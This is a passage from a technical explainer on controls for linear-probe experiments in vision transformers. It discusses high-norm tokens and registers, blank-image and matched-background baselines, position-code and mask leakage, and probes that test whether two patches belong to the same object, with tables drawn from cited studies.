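Within each row, the encoder, the dataset and the type of classifier are the same, so the difference between the first two columns comes from the choice of token. That choice changes accuracy by 62 points on Aircraft and 74 on Cars, but by only 2 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has ten broad categories, such as ships and frogs, and even an ordinary token from a picture of a ship may be enough to rule out the other nine. Aircraft, Cars and CUB require the classifier to distinguish between very similar categories, and ordinary tokens seem to hold much less of the information needed for that.

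High-norm tokens also contain less information about their own patches than normal tokens do. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict a token's position in the grid, and these were 41.7% accurate for normal tokens but 22.8% accurate for high-norm ones. Linear models that reconstructed a patch's pixels also made larger errors with high-norm tokens. A high-norm token from a patch of sky therefore describes that patch poorly, even though it can describe an aeroplane elsewhere in the picture well.

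The gap on ImageNet is only 3 points here, but others found larger ones. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) probed the Large version of DINOv2 and got 84.5% from a high-norm token, 85.6% from the CLS token and 73.3% from a token at the centre of the image. ImageNet photographs usually have their subject near the centre, so the central token probably lay on the object in many of them. It still scored 11 points lower than the high-norm token, which usually comes from the background.

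In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the ImageNet test with the same size of DINOv2 as Darcet and colleagues. They got 50.0% from normal tokens and 68.3% from high-norm ones. They used a different cutoff, counting the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm, and trained on 200,000 images that each had at least one such token. The ImageNet result for a "random normal token" differs by 16 points between these two studies of the same encoder design. An experimenter can use a baseline from another paper only by repeating its procedure exactly, even if the encoder is the same.

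### How high-norm tokens form

Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm tokens in the 40-layer version of DINOv2 separate from the rest around layer 15. These tokens appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to form over patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, such as uniform background. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder reuses tokens with redundant content to store and process information about the whole image.

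Jiang and colleagues traced the increase in length to a few neurons. In a Base-size OpenCLIP model, an open version of CLIP, high-norm tokens appear after the small network that follows attention in layer 6. Fewer than ten of that network's neurons have consistently high activations at those tokens. When Jiang and colleagues copied the highest activations of such neurons to a different patch position and set them to zero elsewhere, the high-norm token appeared at the new position. However, the encoder depends on having these activations somewhere, since setting them to zero everywhere reduced its ImageNet classification accuracy, measured without a trained probe, by about 20%.

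Ma and colleagues investigated an earlier stage of the process. In 100 photographs, they looked for background patches that received more attention from the CLS token than any patch on an object did, and called them "rogue" tokens. In the Large version of DINOv2, these tokens had an average norm of 523 near the end of the network, compared with 57 for tokens on objects and 54 for other background tokens. The changes happened in a consistent order:

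1. Around layers 13 to 15, the rogue tokens began to give the CLS token unusually high attention weights, up to 0.40.
2. Around layer 17, their norms rose sharply.
3. Around layers 18 to 20, the CLS token began to give them unusually high attention weights in return.

The order alone doesn't prove that the first step causes the others, so Ma and colleagues capped the attention weight from each patch token to the CLS token and spread the excess over the patches. With a cap of 0.3, the average norm of the rogue tokens fell from 523 to 354. It fell to 173 with a cap of 0.1, and to 124 with no attention to the CLS token. The norms of other tokens fell by less than 10%. Much of the increase in norm therefore depends on information that these patches receive from the CLS token. However, 124 is more than twice the norm of an ordinary token, so there must be other causes.

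Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the encoder somewhere else to store this information. They added register tokens to the input before training and discarded them at the output. With registers, the patch tokens no longer included any high-norm ones. They checked where the information had gone by probing two models on Aircraft:

| Model | CLS token | Normal patch token | High-norm patch token | Register |
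|---|---|---|---|---|
| without registers | 84.6 | 15.5 | 73.3 | none |
| with one register | 85.2 | 14.5 | none | 71.1 |

The register took over the role of the high-norm tokens, while ordinary patch tokens changed little. Jiang and colleagues achieved a similar result without retraining by adding an empty token to a trained encoder and moving the high activations there. In DINOv2, this token predicted ImageNet categories with 84.5% accuracy, the same as a high-norm patch token.

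### The effect on single draws and on averages

High-norm tokens are rare, so they have little effect on the average accuracy of single random draws. If 2.37% of tokens are high-norm, and the Aircraft accuracies from the first table apply to each group, the baseline is

$$0.0237 \times 79.1 + 0.9763 \times 17.1 = 18.6$$

That is 1.5 points above the accuracy for normal tokens alone. The real increase would probably be smaller, because few of the random tokens used to train the probe have high norms.

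One token in 42 supports an accuracy of 79%, so some information about the type of aircraft exists outside the object's own tokens. The figure of 18.6% can obscure this because a single-token baseline measures what a typical token provides. A low baseline doesn't show that every token elsewhere in the image lacks the information.

Averages are much more sensitive. If one of $m$ tokens is $r$ times as long as each of the others, its share of their summed length is

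$$\frac{r}{r + m - 1}$$

If one of 13 averaged tokens is ten times as long as each of the others, it contributes $10/22$, or 45%, of their summed length. With equal lengths, each token would contribute 8%.

The long token's influence on the direction of the average can be greater still, because the other tokens partly cancel out when they point in different directions. Let each of the other 12 have length 1, and let the cosine of the angle between any two of them be $c$. Their sum then has length

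$$\sqrt{12 + 132c}$$

If the other 12 tokens are at right angles to each other, $c = 0$ and their sum has length 3.5. If $c = 0.5$, the sum has length 8.8. The long token, with length 10, is longer than this sum unless $c$ is above 0.67.

If each token independently has a 2.37% chance of being high-norm, 27% of averages over 13 random tokens will include at least one high-norm token. In an average over the whole image, high-norm tokens would account for about 20% of the sum of all token norms.

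These shares apply to tokens taken before the encoder's final normalisation, which is where Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues both measured norms. Normalisation subtracts the mean of each token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which gives the tokens similar norms. Averaging normalised tokens therefore avoids most of the unequal weighting, but the average still includes the high-norm token's information about the whole image, at about the same weight as any other token.

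Length can also affect how the probe trains. With the perceptron rule described earlier, a mistake on a token ten times as long moves the weights ten times as far. A few high-norm tokens in the training set could therefore change the final boundary a lot, even if they barely affect test accuracy directly.

### Why off-object controls are especially exposed

High-norm tokens occur mainly in the background, so a control restricted to off-object tokens is more likely to include them. If an object covers 20% of the image and all the high-norm tokens lie outside it, they make up 3.0% of off-object tokens, compared with 2.37% of all tokens. An average of 13 off-object tokens then has a 32% chance of including at least one, while an average of the same number of object tokens includes none.

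Position can make the mismatch worse. Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm tokens are more common near the image border, and that more than 20% of tokens at some positions are high-norm. If an experimenter took all 13 control tokens from such positions, about 95% of the averages would include at least one high-norm token, again assuming the tokens are independent.

For the main subject of a photograph, this should raise the control's accuracy and make the effect of location look too small. The direction of the bias is less certain for minor objects. High-norm tokens and the CLS token carry similar information about an image, and in the COCO experiment the CLS token predicted secondary objects less accurately than a single token on the object did. The classification tests above used one label per image, so they don't show how much information a high-norm token carries about a minor object,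 such as a cup at the edge of a table.

Removing high-norm tokens does not remove all broadcast information from the background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* treats a high norm as the sign of a problem, but *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* measures each patch token's cosine similarity to the CLS token, which does not depend on norm. For ImageNet images with one annotated object, the most similar patch fell inside the object's bounding box in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer and 41.5% for a version with registers. The registers had therefore removed the high norms without moving the similarity back to the object. A convolutional network scored 68.4%.

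The test described earlier, which covered background patches, ranked patches by their similarity to the CLS token. Masking the most similar patches first did not lower accuracy, even with more than half of an image's patches masked, and in one case raised it by 1.2 points. Masking the least similar patches first reduced accuracy sharply. However, similarity to the CLS token doesn't show how accurately a probe could identify a particular object from those background tokens.

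### Norm does not mean the same thing in every encoder

Baxevanakis and colleagues tested six encoders on ImageNet, comparing a normal token with one whose norm was in the top 2%. Swin and PVT have no CLS token, so the last column gives the accuracy of their averaged tokens instead.

| Encoder | Normal token | Token from the longest 2% | CLS token or average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0 | 68.3 | 81.6 |
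| OpenCLIP, Base | 59.2 | 69.5 | 75.8 |
| DeiT III, medium | 69.2 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6 | 57.0 | 74.8 |
| Swin, small | 74.1 | 76.2 | 82.0 |
| PVT, version b2 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 80.9 |

The small DINOv2 has no distinct group of high-norm tokens, but a percentile cutoff still selects 2% of its tokens. These are the highest-norm ordinary tokens, and a probe predicts the category from them only 1.4 points better than from the rest. In PVT, which shrinks its token grid in stages, a probe predicts the category less accurately from the highest-norm tokens than from normal ones, but it predicts their grid position without error.

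Encoders that don't rely on attention vary in the same way. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) compares two encoders related to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. In MambaOut, classification is most accurate when it uses only a few tokens with the largest norms, and accuracy falls as more tokens are included. In VMamba, accuracy varies little with the share of tokens used, which suggests that category information is spread more evenly across tokens.

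The percentile problem also makes one recent result hard to interpret. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which break a token down into a small number of active features, on register tokens and on high-norm patch tokens. They found that register features mostly matched recognisable concepts, while high-norm features mostly matched background and texture, which seems to contradict the probing results. However, they used the small DINOv2 and defined high-norm tokens as the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms, a proportion taken from the giant model. Neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found a distinct high-norm group in the small model, so many of these tokens may be ordinary background tokens.

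Attention is not a reliable substitute for norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches in DINOv2-Large that received high attention from the CLS token but did not have especially large norms at the output. The choice of layer may explain part of this. Ma and colleagues observed that norms in that model drop sharply in the last layer, so a token can have a very large norm one layer earlier and still pass a norm check at the output.

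### Shuffled and random registers

An experimenter can use a token from a different image, or noise, instead of another token from the same image. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) used both controls in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* to test whether registers add anything to a complete set of patch tokens.

They trained linear probes to predict simple properties of an image's appearance from the tokens of a Base-size DINOv2 with four registers. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in a property that the probe explains on new images. Given all the patch tokens, the probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.573 for the image's mean colour, and adding the four registers raised this to 0.663. For an 8 by 8 pixel thumbnail, the increase was much smaller, from 0.241 to 0.247.

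A probe with more inputs has more weights to fit, so Drexlin and colleagues repeated the test with three replacements for the registers:

| Added to the patch tokens | Change in $R^2$, mean colour | Change in $R^2$, thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| the image's own registers | +0.089 | +0.006 |
| shuffled registers | about 0 | −0.0008 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.001 | −0.0004 |
| zeros | 0 | 0 |

Gaussian noise tests whether extra inputs help by themselves. Shuffled registers are a stricter control, because they are real registers that lack only the correct pairing with the image. Since neither helped, the gain for mean colour must come from information about the particular image. That information may also be present in the patch tokens, in a form the linear probe used less well.

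A control of this kind means something different when the model that receives it can't adapt. In a second experiment, Drexlin and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct images from patch tokens and registers, then froze it and changed the registers. The visual difference from the original image (lower is better) was 0.104 with the image's own registers, 0.112 with registers predicted from the image's patch tokens, 0.129 with the average register values of the training set, and 0.133 with predicted registers shuffled between images.

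In the first experiment, each probe could learn to give useless inputs little weight, so the shuffled registers did almost no harm. The fixed decoder could not learn to do this, and shuffled registers made its output worse. Performance was also slightly worse with shuffled registers than with average ones, probably because shuffled registers supply specific information about the wrong image. A drop in performance after a replacement can therefore reflect misleading input as well as the loss of useful information.

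### Excluding, stratifying or reporting separately

The first step is to plot the norms of the patch tokens at the layer that supplies them, before any normalisation. If the plot has two peaks, the cutoff belongs in the gap between them. Darcet and colleagues used 150 for the giant DINOv2, and Jiang and colleagues used 75 for a Base-size OpenCLIP, so a cutoff chosen for one encoder doesn't carry over to another. If there is only one peak, as Baxevanakis and colleagues found for the Base version of DINOv2, there is no distinct group of tokens to remove. Some encoders have a single peak with a long tail, where any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, so it is worth checking whether the result changes with the cutoff.

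What to do next depends on the claim:

- **Exclude high-norm tokens** to compare an object's tokens with ordinary tokens elsewhere. The same cutoff has to apply to the object's tokens, and the number removed from each group should be reported. The resulting baseline can't support a claim about everything outside the object.
- **Stratify by norm** to measure the effect of location with both kinds of token present. The experimenter sorts tokens into ranges of norm and draws control tokens in the same proportions as the object's tokens. This matters most for averages.
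- **Report high-norm tokens separately** to test whether information about the object is available anywhere else in the image. The most informative off-object tokens then matter more than the typical ones.

To report accuracy separately for high-norm and normal tokens, a study has to sample each kind deliberately. Drawing one random token from each of 1,000 test images would yield only about 24 high-norm tokens, and an accuracy of 79% on 24 tokens has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. Drawing one high-norm token per image would give a larger sample, but some images may have none. The comparison with normal tokens should then use only images that have both kinds, since images with large uniform backgrounds may be easier or harder to classify than others.

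Using an encoder with registers avoids high-norm patch tokens, but training with registers produces a different encoder, whose results may not apply to the original. Jiang and colleagues' method keeps the original weights and left DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 86.3%, but it does alter the tokens. With either approach, the remaining background tokens may still contain information about the object.

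## Blank images and matched background patches

A random token differs from an object's token in both content and position, so a random-token baseline can't separate their effects. *Sparse Groundings*, a benchmark on the ICML 2026 website, uses a separate control for each. It tests claims that an encoder represents identity, colour, position, scale, spatial relations or the number of objects, and that it handles distractors. It covers six encoders and two sets of sparse-autoencoder features, mainly using objects on a plain grey canvas. Each claim gets a card listing the property, controls, method and verdict, and the benchmark gives no overall score.

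### Three readouts with equal patch counts

All three readouts use the same number of patches:

| Readout | Object's own patches | Rest of the image | Patch positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | read | reaches the tokens through attention | the object's |
| Blank same-footprint | replaced by a uniform image | replaced by a uniform image | the object's |
| Matched background | not read | kept | not necessarily the object's |

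For the blank same-footprint readout, the experimenter runs a uniform image through the encoder and takes the tokens at the positions the object covered in the original image. This keeps the position codes, the number of patches and the shape of the footprint, but removes the object, the scene and any broadcast information.

The matched-background readout keeps the image's context and the patch count but removes the object. This could mean erasing the object from the image, or leaving it there and reading only other patches. The results suggest the second meaning, because the benchmark found that object identity was recoverable from non-object patches, and little would remain to identify an object erased from a plain grey canvas. With the object still in the image, the readout excludes only the tokens at the object's own patches and keeps the information about the object that the encoder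 has spread to other patches.

### Why a blank image gives the right answer

The clearest failure concerns position. The probe has to name the cell of a 7 by 7 grid that contains the object. The procedure is easiest to follow with a 14 by 14 token grid, where each cell covers four tokens:

1. The object appears in one of the 49 cells, and that cell is the correct label.
2. The experimenter uses the object's location to choose which tokens to average.
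3. Each token contains some trace of its position code, so the average depends on which cell the tokens came from.
4. The probe learns which averages go with which cell.
5. For the control, the experimenter replaces the image with a blank one but chooses the same tokens. The average still depends on the cell.

The label enters at step 2, before the probe receives any input. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.991 with tokens from SigLIP 2, an encoder trained to match images with text, and 0.998 with a blank image read at the same positions. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the per-class accuracies, so guessing or always naming the same cell would score 1/49, or about 0.02. All eight representations showed the same pattern, with balanced accuracies of 0.978 or above.

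It may seem odd that the blank image did slightly better than the real ones. A likely reason, which is not in the benchmark's own account, is that the blank readout has almost no noise. Let $g_i$ be the token at position $i$ in the blank image. For a footprint $M$ of $m$ patches, the readout is

$$r(M) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in M} g_i$$

This depends only on the footprint. If every object filled its cell exactly, there would be only 49 possible readouts, and every test vector would be a copy of a training vector. A linear probe can almost always separate so few points in 768 dimensions. Real objects add variation within each cell, which makes the task slightly harder.

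A near-perfect blank score therefore doesn't require a strong position code, since small but perfectly consistent differences are enough. The score shows that choosing tokens by location can reveal the answer, but not how much of the 0.991 came from position codes. A more informative test would be to apply the probe trained on object tokens, unchanged, to the blank tokens. If it still predicted the right cell, it must have learned the position code. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because blank tokens may differ too much from the ones it was trained on.

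The blank result also doesn't show that SigLIP 2 fails to represent where objects are. Testing that requires a readout that doesn't depend on the object's location, such as the CLS token or the average of all patch tokens. A blank image then produces the same vector every time, so the probe always gives the same answer and its balanced accuracy is exactly 1/49. Any higher score on real images must come from the images. A low score could still result from averaging a small object with many other patches.

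### How much position information remains

Position codes matter here only if they are still present at the layer that the probe reads. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured this at the output of several encoders. For each image, they fitted a linear model on about 2.5% of the patches to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from its token, then tested it on the other patches. They used microscope images, textures and white noise, which mostly lack a natural top or bottom. The table gives $R^2$ for five of the encoders.

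| Encoder | Microscope images | Textures | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small plus | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2, Base | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| MAE, Base | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| DeiT, Base | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, Base | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |

A negative value means the model predicted held-out patches worse than a constant guess would. The encoders trained without labels kept far more linearly decodable position information than CLIP or the ImageNet classifier DeiT. A low value doesn't rule out the leak, because the linear model had few training patches and their content varied, whereas a blank image gives a probe repeated, noise-free examples.

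Recovering a patch's exact position is much harder than recovering an approximate one, such as one of 49 cells, from several tokens. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that linear probes identified a patch's exact position almost perfectly in early layers of a supervised encoder and of DINOv2 with registers, but accuracy fell to about 20% in the deepest layers. That is still about 40 to 50 times nominal chance, since the encoders have 196 and 256 positions.

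The same work describes a way to remove the code. It splits the token at position $p$ in image $x$ into three parts:

$$f_p(x) = \mu + \mu_p + c_p(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all images and positions, $\mu_p$ is the average at position $p$ minus $\mu$, and $c_p(x)$ is the remainder. Linear probes on the remainder recovered position only at chance level. In photographs, though, $\mu_p$ also reflects what usually appears at that position, such as sky near the top, so subtracting it removes some image content.

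In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) instead estimated position codes from an image of pure noise. They passed the noise through DINOv3, found the main directions in which the resulting tokens varied, and removed those directions from the tokens of real images. This improved the matching of corresponding points between images by up to 6.6 percentage points. Pawlowsky and colleagues tried a cruder correction, setting the four most position-dependent channels of a small DINOv2 to zero, but $R^2$ on microscope images fell only from 0.86 to 0.84.

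These corrections suit claims about identity or colour, where position is a nuisance variable, but they would remove the property being tested if the claim were about position.

### What else a mask can reveal

A mask can also leak information about an object's category. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a similar leak in tests of attribution methods, which rate how much each pixel matters to a classifier's decision. Such tests often delete the highest-rated pixels and measure how well a retrained classifier does with the rest. When Rong and colleagues trained a network on the deletion masks alone, without pixel values, it reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

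They separate the two sources of information with an identity from information theory. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the input that the classifier receives:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the total information the input contains about the class. On the right, $I(C;x'\mid M)$ is what the content adds once the mask is known, and $I(C;M)$ is what the mask alone provides. The last term subtracts any class information in the mask that is missing from the input. In a blank same-footprint readout, the mask determines the input, so the content term is zero and any class information a probe decodes must come from the mask.

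Averaging discards most of a mask's outline but can preserve the number of patches. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) found that averages of word vectors similarly preserve information about sentence length. Classifiers predicted which of eight length ranges a sentence belonged to with 45–65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range. Replacing every word with a random one reduced accuracy only slightly. Adi and colleagues believe one of the main reasons the classifiers can predict length is that the norm of the average vector shrinks as more words go into it.

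The same can happen with patch tokens. If $m$ tokens each have length 1 and any two have cosine similarity $c$, the length of their average is

$$\|\bar{x}\| = \sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{m}}$$

For unrelated tokens, $c = 0$, and going from 4 to 16 patches halves the average's length from 0.50 to 0.25. With $c = 0.5$, the length falls only from 0.79 to 0.73, but a probe may still use the difference. Patch count can help identify a category, since buses usually cover more patches than cups. If the claim is about scale, patch count is nearly the same as the property being probed.

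A control with as many patches as the object gets the same advantage from patch count. If an object covers 30 patches, so does its control, and patch count alone shouldn't create a gap between them. A single random token doesn't match the object's patch count when the object readout is an average.

### What the background patches contained

According to *Sparse Groundings*, identity and attributes such as colour could be recovered from non-object patches as well as from object patches in every encoder. A grey canvas has no scene clues, such as the rails under a train. The object probably stayed in the image, in which case attention is the most plausible way its identity reached the other patches. Patch count could have contributed if some categories were consistently larger than others.

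The benchmark also includes a test on photographs from LVIS, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The object readout in this test used bounding boxes, which usually include some background in the corners. It still did better than the strongest control in five of the six encoders. In MAE, the matched background did better than the object readout, as it had on the grey canvas. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches from visible ones, which may cause each token to carry information about its surroundings.

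The two results are compatible because information about an object can be available throughout an image and still be easier to decode at the object itself.

The benchmark then compares these evidence profiles with performance on practical tasks. Profiles matched to the task agreed with results on ADE20K (labelling every pixel) and NYUv2 (estimating depth). They also provided some evidence about finding objects from descriptions in RefCOCO+. They did not predict how well encoders distinguished species in iNat, and their relationship with counting in FSC-147 was fragile. With only six encoders, these comparisons are imprecise, and a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

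### Weaknesses of the controls

A blank image is unlike anything in an encoder's normal training data, but there is some evidence that it still reveals how position affects the encoder's output. In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave DINOv2 an input of zeros and found patterns much like the position-related ones in its output for a photograph of a cat. The patterns were absent in a version trained without position codes. However, their model of the output also includes an interaction between content and position, and a blank image can't reproduce that interaction for a dog or a chair.

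Blank images may also exaggerate position codes. Cuttano and colleagues found that false matches between images, based on position alone, typically occurred in areas with little content, such as uniform background. Pawlowsky and colleagues reported an $R^2$ of 0.89 for noise but 0.57 for textures in the Base version of DINOv2. High-norm tokens are another risk, because they tend to form over patches that resemble their neighbours, as all patches in a blank image do.

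An experimenter can check for these problems by reading the same footprint in an unrelated photograph. This keeps the positions and patch count but gives the encoder a normal input. The replacement is imperfect because photographs share a common layout. A footprint high in the frame will often land on sky, which favours "kite" over "skis".

Blank images are a simpler control when the claim is that an effect depends on image content. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) altered the internal vectors of two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, along directions associated with spatial relations. With the original images, the measured effect on the answers was 0.156 for Qwen-7B and 0.168 for LLaVA. With a blank canvas, it stayed within 0.04 of zero, which was within the noise. The effect therefore depended on image content, and language patterns alone couldn't explain it.

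Matched background patches from the same image can't occupy the same positions as the object, so a control that keeps the context usually changes the position codes. Kumar and Jain ran into this when they shifted object masks by at least 48 pixels to test whether context effects depended on where the objects were. In a small DINOv2, the ratio of the effect near the masks to the effect far from them fell from 1.35 to 0.91. But the shift also moved the masks away from the centre of the image, so the test couldn't separate the effect of the object's location from that of position in general. Replacing the object with plausible background, as *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does with COCO images, would allow a control to match both context and position.

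An object readout could also beat each control separately without any information from the object's own pixels. Suppose that position codes alone identify one of two categories with 80% accuracy, and that context alone does equally well. If the two cues are independent and their scores are normally distributed, each has a $\mu/\sigma$ of 0.84. A probe that combines them has a $\mu/\sigma$ of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.84 = 1.19$, which corresponds to 88% accuracy, 8 points above either control.

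### What follows when a claim fails

A readout that fails the blank control can't support the claim, because the choice of tokens already reveals the answer. Finding out whether the encoder represents the property requires a different readout.

A probe fails the matched-background control if, for example, it identifies a lone object on a grey canvas equally well from object and background patches. In that case, the encoder clearly contains the object's identity, and the result contradicts only the claim that this information is confined to the object's patches or strongest there. MAE's result on LVIS likewise doesn't show that MAE lacks information about objects.

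In photographs, a probe can identify an object from background patches either because the scene suggests the object or because the encoder has spread information about the object to the background tokens. An experimenter can separate these explanations by replacing the object and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged, for example by putting a cat where a dog had been. If the probe then predicts "cat" from the background tokens, they contain information about the object. If it still predicts "dog", it was probably relying on the scene.

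Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that object and background patches contain the same information, since the two probes may make mistakes on different images. A probe trained on both sets of tokens can test this. If it does better than a probe trained on the background alone, the object tokens add information. This comparison needs a control for the extra inputs, such as shuffling object tokens between images, as Drexlin and colleagues did with registers.

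## Testing whether two patches belong to the same object

Whether two patches belong to the same object is a property of the pair, so a single random token can't serve as the baseline. Random tokens and blank images are controls for claims about a single object, such as its category or position. For pairs, the simplest baseline gives every pair the more common answer. Stricter controls compare same-object pairs with different-object pairs that are equally far apart or whose objects share a category.

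Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide from two frozen tokens whether their patches belong to the same object. They call this property IsSameObject and treat it as evidence of object binding, a term from cognitive science for grouping an object's features into a whole.

### Linear, quadratic and pointwise probes

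Let $x$ and $y$ be two tokens from the same layer, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. Li and colleagues compared four main forms of probe:

$$\text{linear:} \quad \sigma(Wx + Wy + b)$$

$$\text{diagonal quadratic:} \quad \sigma(x^\top \text{diag}(w)\, y + b)$$

$$\text{quadratic:} \quad \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

$$\text{pointwise:} \quad p^\top q, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(W_c x + b), \quad q = \text{softmax}(W_c y + b)$$

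The linear probe gives each token a score and adds the two scores. The diagonal probe multiplies the tokens coordinate by coordinate and takes a weighted sum. The full quadratic probe projects both tokens onto a smaller set of learned directions, using $W_1$ for one token and $W_2$ for the other, and compares the results. $W_2$ is the same as $W_1$ except that some rows have the opposite sign, so swapping the two patches doesn't change the answer. The pointwise probe predicts a category for each patch separately, then calculates the probability that the two categories match.

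From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onward, the quadratic probe was the most accurate. Li and colleagues conclude from its lead over the linear probe that the encoder represents the property in quadratic form. However, a linear probe would do badly at this task with any encoder. Suppose patches $a_1$ and $a_2$ lie on one object and $b_1$ and $b_2$ on another, and write $u(\cdot)$ for the score of a single patch. The two same-object pairs have a total score of

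$$[u(a_1) + u(a_2)] + [u(b_1) + u(b_2)] = [u(a_1) + u(b_1)] + [u(a_2) + u(b_2)]$$

The right side is the total score for two different-object pairs, so a linear probe can't score both same-object pairs above both different-object pairs. Such a probe is more useful as a baseline for what can be learned from each patch separately, for example that a patch of sky usually shares its object with many other patches.

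The pointwise probe controls for category. If it assigns probability 1 to "car" for both patches, the pair scores 1 even if the patches lie on different cars. The quadratic probe's advantage suggests that the tokens contain more than category information, but part of it could have another cause. If the pointwise probe assigns probability 0.5 to "car" and 0.5 to "truck" for two patches of the same vehicle, the pair scores only $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. The quadratic probe can match the patches without classifying the vehicle. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same authors, separates binding from features more directly by subtracting a representation's information about which features are present from its information about which objects are present.

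### Class imbalance

The images came from ADE20K, a collection of densely labelled scenes. At 518 by 518 pixels, DINOv2 divides each image into 37 by 37 patches. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. Li and colleagues resized the images for the other encoders so that the patches covered the same areas, which kept this majority-class rate the same for every encoder.

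The rate of same-object pairs depends on how large the objects are. If object $i$ covers a share $p_i$ of an image, two random patches lie on the same object with probability about $\sum_i p_i^2$. For five objects that cover 45%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the image, this is 0.285, close to the 27.4% in ADE20K. The largest object accounts for 71% of the same-object pairs in this example, so a probe's accuracy on same-object pairs can depend mainly on a few large objects.

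The table gives each encoder's best accuracy at any layer. The last column is the share of the majority rule's errors that the probe removes:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.726}{1 - 0.726}$$

| Encoder | Best accuracy | Points above 72.6% | Share of possible error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 | 51% |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 | 54% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 | 64% |
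| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 | 59% |
| ImageNet classifier, Large | 84.2% | 11.6 | 42% |
| CLIP, Large | 82.9% | 10.3 | 38% |
| MAE, Large | 76.3% | 3.7 | 14% |

These figures come from the conference proceedings version. Another version of the paper gives the same three scores to different encoders, with 84.2% for CLIP, 82.9% for MAE and 76.3% for the ImageNet classifier. However, that version's appendix describes MAE as close to the baseline, which agrees with the order in the table.

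A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake the probe makes. With DINOv2-Large, the probe is wrong on 9.8% of pairs. If all of these errors were on same-object pairs, it would miss 36% of those pairs and never merge two objects. If they were all on different-object pairs, it would recognise every same-object pair but wrongly join 13% of the others. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair would show how often the probe makes each mistake.

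Li and colleagues tested a stricter baseline than the majority-class rate. It predicts "same" whenever the distance between two patches is below a single learned cutoff, and it was 77.2% accurate. They refer to the distance between embeddings, meaning the tokens themselves, but they also say the rule captures statistics of the dataset, which would fit distance in the image better. The trained probe on MAE did slightly worse than this rule, while the probe on DINOv2-Large made 57% fewer errors than the rule.

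Li and colleagues also tried baselines that use the cosine similarity or dot product of the two tokens and train only an offset. All were less accurate than the quadratic probe. However, the formulas printed in the appendix put a minus sign in front of the similarity, which gives more similar patches a *lower* probability of belonging to the same object. If this isn't a misprint, it put these baselines at a disadvantage.

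### A weak encoder as a control on architecture

MAE and the ImageNet classifier are both Large vision transformers with patches, position codes and self-attention. If the architecture, the layout of objects in ADE20K or the capacity of the probe were enough to produce a high score, MAE should score high too. It scores low, so the procedure doesn't automatically find binding in every vision transformer. Li and colleagues conclude that binding is an ability encoders acquire through particular kinds of training.

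The low score doesn't show that MAE lacks the information, since it may partly reflect how MAE received the images. Li and colleagues gave DINOv2 each image whole but cut the enlarged image into several crops for CLIP. Tokens from different crops can't exchange information, so any pair that spans two crops would be harder to judge. If they also cropped the images for MAE, this could have lowered its score.

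MAE did much better in a different test. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the same kind of quadratic probe on images with two identical blobs, placed 5 to 12 pixels apart so that the probe couldn't fully solve the task from distance alone. The probe reached 99.0% with a Base-size MAE, the highest of seven encoders, compared with 98.7% for DINOv2 and a majority-class rate of 50.1%.

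Tartaglini and Lepori then disrupted the outlines of the blobs by rotating each patch, or by shuffling an object's patches among the positions it covered. Accuracy with MAE fell to 87.3% in the better of these two conditions. Some of the drop may have occurred because scrambled blobs were unlike the probe's training images. That accuracy is still 37 points above the majority-class rate, so the probe must be using something other than a continuous outline. It may be using how close the patches are to each other, since shuffling patches within a blob leaves the blob in the same place.

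### How nearness can pass for binding

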